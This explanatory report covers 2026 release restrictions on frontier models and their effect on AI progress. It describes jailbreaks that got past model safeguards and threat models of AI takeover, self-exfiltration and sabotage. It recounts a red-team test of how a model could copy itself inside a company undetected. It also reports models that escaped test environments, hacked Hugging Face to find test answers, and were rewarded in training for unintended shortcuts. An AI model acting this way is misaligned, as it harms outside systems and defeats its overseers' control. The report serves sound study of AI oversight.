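The first intervention came on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two versions of a single underlying model. The US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls normally restrict what companies can send abroad, but under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner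 inside the country can also count as an export.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The directive cited national security, but the letter gave no details of the concern.

The government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models and found they could do the same. It complied with the directive but disputed that such a narrow finding justified withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

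Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with officials and Amazon on a fix, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. The company trained a new classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests and answers, that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found them extraordinarily strong.

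Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Other Mythos 5 partners, including foreign ones, had to wait while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

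The settlement also covered future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on later releases and tell the government about malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

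This is the clearest case described here of the government limiting internal deployment. The directive covered only foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff could legally keep using the models. In its two statements, Anthropic did not say how many foreign employees lost access, when they got it back or how this affected their work, and it mentioned no restriction on training.

Anthropic had also built its own restriction into Fable 5 to stop it from helping with tasks relevant to developing frontier language models. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company did this because it was concerned about accelerating AI development. At first, users could not see when Anthropic had sent such a request to a weaker model, but the company agreed to make this visible after complaints.

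### The GPT-5.6 preview

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Axios' source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before the directive against Anthropic.

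OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 customers it did not name. The administration's new review procedure was still incomplete, according to an Associated Press report published as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The limit covered all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), although OpenAI said that only Sol, the strongest, advanced the frontier. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organisations could also use versions with weaker safeguards.

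OpenAI judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold. It still gave two reasons of its own for a phased release, the large step up in capability and uncertainty about what people could do by combining the model with other tools. This makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from the government's request. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

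In further testing before the public release, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviour that the safeguards should block, so it is more serious than the narrow kind Amazon had found in Fable 5. OpenAI said it dealt with these jailbreaks before the release.

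OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration. Outside access began before the preview, since one tester quoted by Axios, the head of a software company, had already been using the model for months. The request concerned the release to customers, and the reports mention no condition on training or on OpenAI's internal use.

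### The review framework and later models

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline, but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with industry representatives. The companies at the meeting, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

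Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the review, covered models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so the review would come after most of the training and testing.

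It is unclear whether the framework limits internal deployment. Axios reported that "employees" would have limited access to a model during the 30 days, but did not specify whose employees. If they are the developer's, the review would restrict the company's own work with the model for up to a month. Government employees seem more likely, because the order called for rules on confidentiality and insider risk to protect models while the government has access to them.

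The threshold for coverage is classified, and public reports do not make clear which later models went through the review. The companies did announce their own staged releases. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the personal website mythos.one. Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted organisations.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests, after finding that the model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Businesses got access first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to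 Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The wider release would not include the strongest cybersecurity functions.

Anthropic has since made its restricted access system more permanent. In October it opened three access tiers that security professionals can apply for, and moved existing Project Glasswing members into one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same split for the next model, with Mythos 5.2 available to vetted security teams and life scientists, and Fable 5.2 to everyone else. Anthropic gives no date for opening Mythos 5.2 to everyone.

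### Length of each delay

None of the limits in the table applied to training, though a limit on release could affect development indirectly, for example by reducing revenue. OpenAI's two-week halt to certain frontier training in 2026 was a separate measure.

| Case | Who set the limit | Length of delay | Steps affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | About nine months for the full model | Public release |
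| Mythos Preview, from 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | No public release; nine weeks until the comparable Fable 5 | Public release |
| Wider access to Mythos Preview, from about the end of April | White House, by request | About a month | Limited release to new partners |
| Executive order of 2 June | US government, with voluntary participation | Up to 30 days for each covered model | Limited release, and so public release too |
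| Fable 5, from 12 June | US government, by directive | 19 days | Public release; internal deployment for foreign employees |
| Mythos 5, from 12 June | US government, by directive | 14 days for the first US organisations, longer for others | Limited release; internal deployment for foreign employees |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | Limited release, restricted to approved customers; public release |
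| GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | OpenAI | Days planned for most paying customers, after an earlier delay for safety tests; no end date for the strongest cyber functions | Public release |
| Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Anthropic | No end date; the public uses the Fable versions | Public release of the version with looser safeguards |

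## Whether delaying release slows capability growth

None of the release limits of 2026 stopped a company from training its next model. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The AI commentator Andrew Curran, quoted in Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, argued that the request slowed how fast companies could release models but not how fast they could train them, and he disagreed with people who welcomed it as a pause. He expected the capability gap between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use to "steadily widen" as a result.

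Mowshowitz agreed about training and expected OpenAI to work on its next model on the same schedule. But he thought slower releases would leave the public "a fixed amount behind" where it would otherwise be, with no cumulative damage to American AI. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz measured the gap in months and Curran measured it in capability, and how much capability a month adds depends on how fast the models improve.

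### The size of the gap

Suppose a company's best internal model doubles in capability every T months, and the public gets each model d months late. The internal model is then always 2^(d/T) times as capable as the public one.

Capability has no natural unit, which makes T hard to choose. One common measure is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete with 50% reliability. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited a METR finding that this task length doubles about every four months. METR's older estimate was seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer one at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. The table uses seven months, four months and a hypothetical two months to illustrate the formula, and does not measure any company's actual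 lead.

| Delay | Lead if capability doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| One month | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| Two months | 1.22 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Four months | 1.49 | 2 | 4 |

With a four-month doubling time, the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its public release correspond to a lead of about 8%, and the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and the comparable Fable 5 to about 43%. These leads stay the same from year to year unless delays lengthen or progress speeds up.

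Delays did not lengthen during 2026, except for the high-risk functions that Anthropic reserves indefinitely for vetted users of Mythos. The delay for those functions grows every month.

Faster progress is the more likely way for Curran's prediction to come true. If T halves, the ratio squares, so a ratio of 2 becomes 4 even though the public waits no longer than before. But the release limit would not cause that growth, since a company that spends two months on ordinary testing before each release would pull ahead of its customers in the same way.

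Curran's prediction also holds if one subtracts the two capabilities instead of dividing them. If the delay and the doubling time are both four months, the public model can handle four-hour tasks when the internal model can handle eight-hour ones. Four months later, the public model can handle eight-hour tasks and the internal model sixteen-hour ones. The ratio is still 2, but the difference has grown from four hours to eight.

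Only the extra wait caused by a government review belongs in d. The full waiting period would overstate the review's effect, because companies need some time before a release anyway. Mowshowitz called the first few weeks of the process mostly "free" for this reason.

### Revenue and investment

A release limit can still affect training indirectly, for example by reducing the money available for it. Hours after Anthropic received the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Albergotti (2026) wrote in the Semafor article *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the pause safety experts had been calling for "may finally have happened". He argued that if the directive was real policy and not just retribution for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, other companies would face the same rule. Developing frontier models would then become unprofitable, and perhaps illegal, because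 so many foreigners work on them.

The condition did not hold, because the government's request to OpenAI two weeks later covered customers but not staff, and the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models before the end of June. Albergotti's reading therefore better describes what a permanent, industry-wide rule could do than what this one did.

Revenue matters for capability because it pays for compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls this a flywheel and reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

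If a company's revenue is growing eightfold a year and a two-week delay pushes its whole revenue curve back by two weeks, it would earn about 8% less at any given date. The true loss is probably smaller, since customers keep paying for older models in the meantime. The loss would also take a while to affect training, because companies arrange their computing capacity far ahead. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of capacity three years ahead of schedule.

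Investors did not seem to mind that Anthropic was withholding its best model. According to Fudan University, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation about a week before 1 June, when Mythos Preview had been withheld from the public for about seven weeks. Fudan University also argues that Anthropic's warnings advertise its technical lead. If so, a voluntary restriction might even attract investment.

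A sudden government order could affect investors differently from a restriction the company chose. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that one good aspect of the directive was that it might raise doubts "that impede venture funding for ever-bigger models". Yudkowsky did not estimate the size of this effect, and he could not yet tell whether the directive would turn out well overall. The Anthropic funding round closed before the directive, so it is not evidence of how investors responded to it.

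The length of the delay matters most for competition. Curran thought Chinese models were roughly nine months behind and would start catching up at once if every American release became slow and staggered. Western companies would then eventually lose customers to equivalent open models, in Curran's view. Mowshowitz accepted the nine-month estimate but calculated that a two-month release process would still leave a seven-month lead, which he considered enough. With a four-month doubling time, the two-month delay would reduce the American lead in released models from a factor of about 4.8 to about 3.4. Mowshowitz was more worried about much longer delays.

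### Compute freed from serving customers

A release delay can also speed up research, because the company can use the chips that would have served customers to train models or run experiments instead.

No company has published how much compute a release delay freed in 2026. The closest evidence is OpenAI's account of an internal restriction in *Research acceleration* (2026). On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI barred its researchers from running the model outside higher-security environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

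These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers moved the chips to other projects within days. OpenAI concludes that compute stays valuable and flexible under new controls, so people who want to slow AI progress should also discuss what happens to the compute those controls free up.

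The same could happen with chips that customers no longer use, but there would often be few of them. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, some customers must have switched to its other models, and their requests still needed chips. A delay before launch frees even fewer chips, because customers keep using the old model for a few more weeks.

How much freed compute adds to progress depends on whether researchers are short of chips or of people. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute becoming a bottleneck. He takes this as evidence against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research later. OpenAI likewise expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks ease. If so, a release delay in 2027 or 2028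 might speed up internal research more than the same delay did in 2026.

### Distillation and research by rivals

Withholding a model can slow competitors that would have learned from it. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is usually cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. The company can't start until it has access to the stronger model, so delaying release also delays distillation. Divyansh Kaushik joked after the Fable directive that China cannot distill leading American models if they no longer exist. American companies may also distill competitors' models. Transformer reported that Elon Musk seemingly admitted in court that xAI distills OpenAI's models.

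Distillation complicates Curran's prediction that Chinese companies would close the gap. If a Chinese company made all its progress independently, a two-month American delay would bring it two months closer to the best released American model. If it depended entirely on distillation, its next model would also come two months late, and the gap in released models would stay the same. Real companies fall somewhere in between. The delay doesn't slow the American leader's training in either case, so distillation mainly affects the size of its lead.

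Rival developers also use released models as research tools, to write code and analyse experiments. A delay keeps them on older tools, but a delay of a few weeks should slow their work only slightly if another company sells a model that is nearly as good. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.5, which was still available, could find the same vulnerabilities that had caused the trouble over Fable 5. The slowdown would be greater if the government held back every leading model at once.

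### User data

A company learns from how customers use its model, both from the failures they run into and, where its terms allow, from their conversations. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and fix jailbreaks. While the model was offline, Anthropic got no new data of this kind from the public.

Losing conversations with customers during a delay probably hurts safeguards and product quality more than raw capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speedup in capability growth to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that time, companies were using more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer, neither of which requires conversations with customers. A company's own staff also find many faults by using its models all day.

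### Foreign employees' access

The Fable directive directly affected research in one way, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called this plausibly, if accidentally, "the first regulation on recursive self-improvement". He meant that the government had restricted who could use a model to build the next one, which ordinary release rules do not restrict.

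Mowshowitz named Amanda Askell and Andrej Karpathy as two Anthropic employees who could no longer work with Mythos 5. Yo Shavit of OpenAI warned that, unless the policy changed, the company's researchers on visas would probably lose access to internal models within a couple of months and be unable to do their jobs. Dave Kasten worried that foreign scientists would leave for laboratories abroad. Their departure would slow American companies and speed up their competitors, so worldwide progress could become either faster or slower.

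The controls lasted 18 days. Foreign staff could still use Anthropic's older models, so they lost only the advantage of the newest ones. A permanent rule would have been much more disruptive, especially if people had started to resign. Of all the indirect effects, restricting staff access to models is the most likely to slow frontier research quickly. It is also the easiest to avoid, because a government can restrict a developer's customers without restricting its employees.

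### The pace of research in 2026

The restrictions of April to July came while AI was taking over more of the companies' research. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. The February figure was below 1%, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

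Anthropic got these figures by drawing about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation, so Anthropic was relying on its own model to judge that model's contribution. The figures also measure the share of work, not its speed. Anthropic adds in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated the pace of frontier development.

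OpenAI reported growth over the same months. Until June, its research agents ran for fewer hours than its human researchers worked. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000 each. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI had restricted work on Astra that month. OpenAI warns that these numbers are easier to collect than to interpret, and that its supply of compute also grew a lot.

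Neither company's figures measure how fast the models improved. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October, with more access than outsiders normally get. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main public result, as summarised in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as over the previous twelve months.

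*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

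Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping researchers to double the pace of progress. In the earlier example, doubling the pace raised the yearly gain in effective compute from ninefold to 81-fold. If compute still triples each year, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three years of progress at the normal threefold rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the normal rate.

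Researchers also need compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, progress depends on the square root of labour and the square root of experiment compute. To double or triple the rate of algorithmic progress with the same compute, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that the productivity gain needed by late 2026 is perhaps tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put it at about twelvefold.

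These numbers depend heavily on the model, but if Cotra is roughly right, much of Anthropic's recent progress came from staff using its own AI models internally. Apart from the rule on foreign employees, none of the government's 2026 restrictions limited this internal use. Cotra also reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and she thinks it already has.

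People outside the companies would have had trouble seeing this. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. In his view, including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument untenable, and it helped raise the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Release delays make this problem worse because outsiders have to wait longer to test a new model.

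### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Another measure of pace is pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's internal record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same set of text, which came from OpenAI's codebase and had been kept out of training.

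Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The break came two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and four months before the staggered release of GPT-5.6, so release limits cannot have caused it. Loss kept falling quickly after those limits began.

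The acceleration may have been a one-time catch-up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then solved the problem. On this account, OpenAI could apply two years of accumulated human research at once around March 2026, with ample compute available. This would produce a sharp acceleration with little contribution from automated research. The data fit this explanation reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply with GPT-5.3.

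Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into units, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph does not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

Even an accurate loss figure leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had similar pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time.

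The break in OpenAI's loss data does not appear in two broader capability indexes, ECI and MCI. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested that differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers could hide a change in the indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone tests this, a sevenfold acceleration in loss is weak evidence that capabilities accelerated by the same factor.

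### Comparison with a year without restrictions

Research sped up in a year that included all these restrictions, but it might have sped up more without them. The published figures provide no basis for estimating how the same companies would have fared in an unrestricted 2026. METR assessed one company in depth, and the loss record comes from another. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced restrictions, and any other American developer could see that its next model might face them too.

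The restrictions were also too short for METR to detect their effect. If the Fable directive had stopped all development at Anthropic for the 19 days that the model was offline, a year's progress would have fallen by 19/365, or about 5%, and METR's estimate of a doubling would have been about 1.9 instead of 2. That difference is too small to detect when the range is 1.1 to 2.9, and the actual effect was certainly much smaller.

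Forecasts from before the restrictions do not help show whether delaying release slows capability growth, because their errors were larger than the effect in question. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR's central estimate was far higher. A forecast error in either direction is poor evidence of how release limits affect the pace of research.

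Some effects of the restrictions may appear only in later models, because the models released in summer 2026 came from earlier training and research. A loss of revenue or investment would reduce the compute available for later models. METR's analysis of pretraining loss uses release dates, so a delayed release makes progress look slightly slower even if training finished on time. Companies might also start to hide what their models can do. The analyst Dylan Patel suggested, perhaps as a joke, that OpenAI should understate its next model's capabilities to avoid export controls.

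Weekly records from inside the companies would be more useful than annual growth rates. OpenAI's figures for August show where its chips went within a week of a new restriction. Similar figures from Anthropic for June, with a count of the employees who lost access, could show whether its research slowed while its foreign staff were locked out.

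## Risks before release and the gap between internal and public models

A company can use its best model to build the next one before releasing either. Many pause advocates think the main danger lies in this period, when rules on release do not yet apply and few people outside the company know what the models can do.

### Theft, misuse and sabotage inside the company

In early 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a model before release is not enough. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which developers have to secure long before anyone uses them.

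METR described three dangers. Someone could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research, copying itself out of the company or persuading people to help it. A test just before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late for anything that happened during internal use. Theft is also the hardest danger to end. A company can stop misuse by switching the model off, but as long as it keeps the weights, someone can steal them.

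METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary. It also wanted companies to test earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle. That last request amounts to a conditional pause, although METR left companies to forecast a model's capabilities.

Apollo Research's primer *AI Behind Closed Doors*, from the same year, focuses on two outcomes. A misaligned model that helps with AI research could cause a loss of control, and a company could use its internal models to gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

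In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would make AGI more dangerous. The essay was published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He predicts that a company with AGI would hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems, because it would fear a public backlash, a faster race with rivals or a government shutdown. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and company leaders and a few officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up with superhuman systems that it wrongly believed to be aligned.

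He guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated May 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites METR's estimate that internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Competition may have helped shorten the wait, since a company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubted for similar reasons that anyone could pull far ahead in secret, and expected steady acceleration with many competitors. A government that delays every company's releases at once would remove some of that pressure.

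METR studied the danger inside companies directly in 2026. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, a tester spent three weeks at Anthropic imagining that he was an evil version of Claude and trying to work out how such a model could start running copies of itself in the company without getting caught (Wiblin (2026)). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also cooperated with the project, which Wiblin calls the first systematic study of what new models could get away with before outsiders know they exist.

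### The argument against delaying release alone

In late June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline and GPT-5.6 was open only to approved customers, the AI Futures Project published *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post criticising the restrictions. METR had already called checks before release insufficient. The AI Futures Project post tentatively argues that delaying release can make people less safe, but cautions that it is unpolished and that its author could easily change their mind.

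The argument starts from a simplified account of how an AI might take over:

1. A company deploys a model internally. Staff can use it and it can do AI research by itself, but the public has no access.
2. The model develops a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does.
4. Otherwise the company deploys the successor internally, and the cycle begins again.

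The author thinks a safety check just before release would come too late, even though the disaster happens at the third step, because the model that did the research has already determined its successor's goals. If that model was misaligned or served a few people inside the company, the same will be true of its successor. The time to intervene is therefore before a company hands its research over to such a model.

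*AI 2027* illustrates this sequence. A model called Agent-4 takes over a company's AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, Agent-5 is superintelligent, and company and government leaders defer to it. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after it could have been stopped. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that events would go this way.

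A company might try never to release a model that could take over. The author grants that this could work in theory, since a model needs more capability to take over from inside a company than after release. But a model that capable might fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. It would also be extremely useful, so a company in a race would want to sell it. Even if the company didn't release the model, it might escape or someone might steal it.

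One reader commented that a model seemed much more likely to take over from inside a company than after release. If so, a check at release would be even less useful, because a takeover would probably happen before the check.

The author recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal deployment also slow down. For models that can almost automate AI research, the author proposes that companies reverse the usual order and release a model to the public before using it for their own research. The author accepts that internal use helps a company assess a model's alignment, but would prefer to try the model first where less is at stake. A model too dangerous for either kind of deployment might also be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it. On such models, the author's position is close to that of the pause advocates.

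### Whether successors inherit goals

The argument depends heavily on the second step, that a model would pass on its goals, and the author gives little evidence for it. To do so deliberately, a model would need goals that stay stable across many tasks, the skill to instil them in another model, and a way to do this without staff noticing. Human researchers do not yet know how to instil chosen goals reliably. A misaligned model might also fail, but this would be little safer, because its successor would then have goals that neither the model nor anyone at the company had chosen.

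The argument also assumes that AI does the research alone. But at Anthropic in August 2026, Claude did none of the measured research work fully on its own. As long as people set the direction and check the results, they have many chances to notice that something is wrong with a successor model. They have fewer as AI takes over more of the work, so the argument is stronger as a warning about the next few years than as a judgement on the releases of June 2026.

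### The Hugging Face breach

Three weeks after the post, a case of harm from an unreleased model became public. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had been looking for the test's answers.

Two models took part in the Hugging Face breach. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI's technical report identifies it as the main driver of the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A rule on public release could not have covered the prototype.

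The breach supports METR's point that a company can put others at risk just by using a model internally. It happened during the kind of test that release reviews depend on, in which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out how much they could do. A government that requires more testing before release could therefore add to the danger unless it also requires secure places to test.

The breach is weaker evidence for the takeover argument. OpenAI found the models fixated on a narrow task and reported no sign that they had a goal of gaining power or shaping a successor, although Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, wrote that they went rogue. OpenAI's investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching a goal by means nobody had intended. A company can thus pass unwanted behavior on to a new model by accident,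 without an older model planning it.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff on 27 June, but they decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents use the internet without permission. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response. Better internal oversight might have prevented this breach without any limit on training or release.

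Outsiders had to rely mostly on OpenAI for an explanation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, without knowing whose AI was responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's first statement gave a basic overview but did not cover everything the models had done. The full technical report came five weeks later. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also assessed the models' behaviour at OpenAI's request. The models had also entered OpenAI's own systems, and if they had damaged only those, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

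A day before OpenAI disclosed the breach, it described another unreleased model that it had paused after the model escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Costs of a wider gap

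A wider gap between internal and public models means fewer people can study the newest ones. Kokotajlo wanted companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He thought such measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for misalignment and checking the company's safety arguments. That range is a guess, but small groups of outsiders have already found problems that companies missed. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours.

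The public also has less time to adjust. METR gives the example of an image generator without safeguards that can produce a realistic picture of any scene. People who don't know it exists are easier to fool because they have less reason to distrust the pictures they see. In *AI 2027*, only one company and a few senior officials see the rapid progress while the public is months behind, which contributes to the lack of an effective response. A gap also makes it harder for advocates to build public pressure for a treaty, since voters are unlikely to demand limits on capabilities they have never seen.

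The third risk of delaying release is concentration of power. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that many people should have frontier capabilities, so that a small group cannot use them to dominate everyone else. Public release probably spreads power less than this suggests, because customers of a hosted model can lose access at any time and can't run nearly as many copies as its developer can. They would still be better placed than people who could not use the model at all.

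Some of these drawbacks would be smaller if companies shared information and gave selected outsiders access. Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their best internal test scores, explain publicly why they think their models are safe, and let employees criticise that explanation openly. These measures would not give terrorists the weights. The June post shares Kokotajlo's concern about secrecy but argues that a limited release misses most of the benefits, because full release shows what a model can do and makes many more people aware of it.

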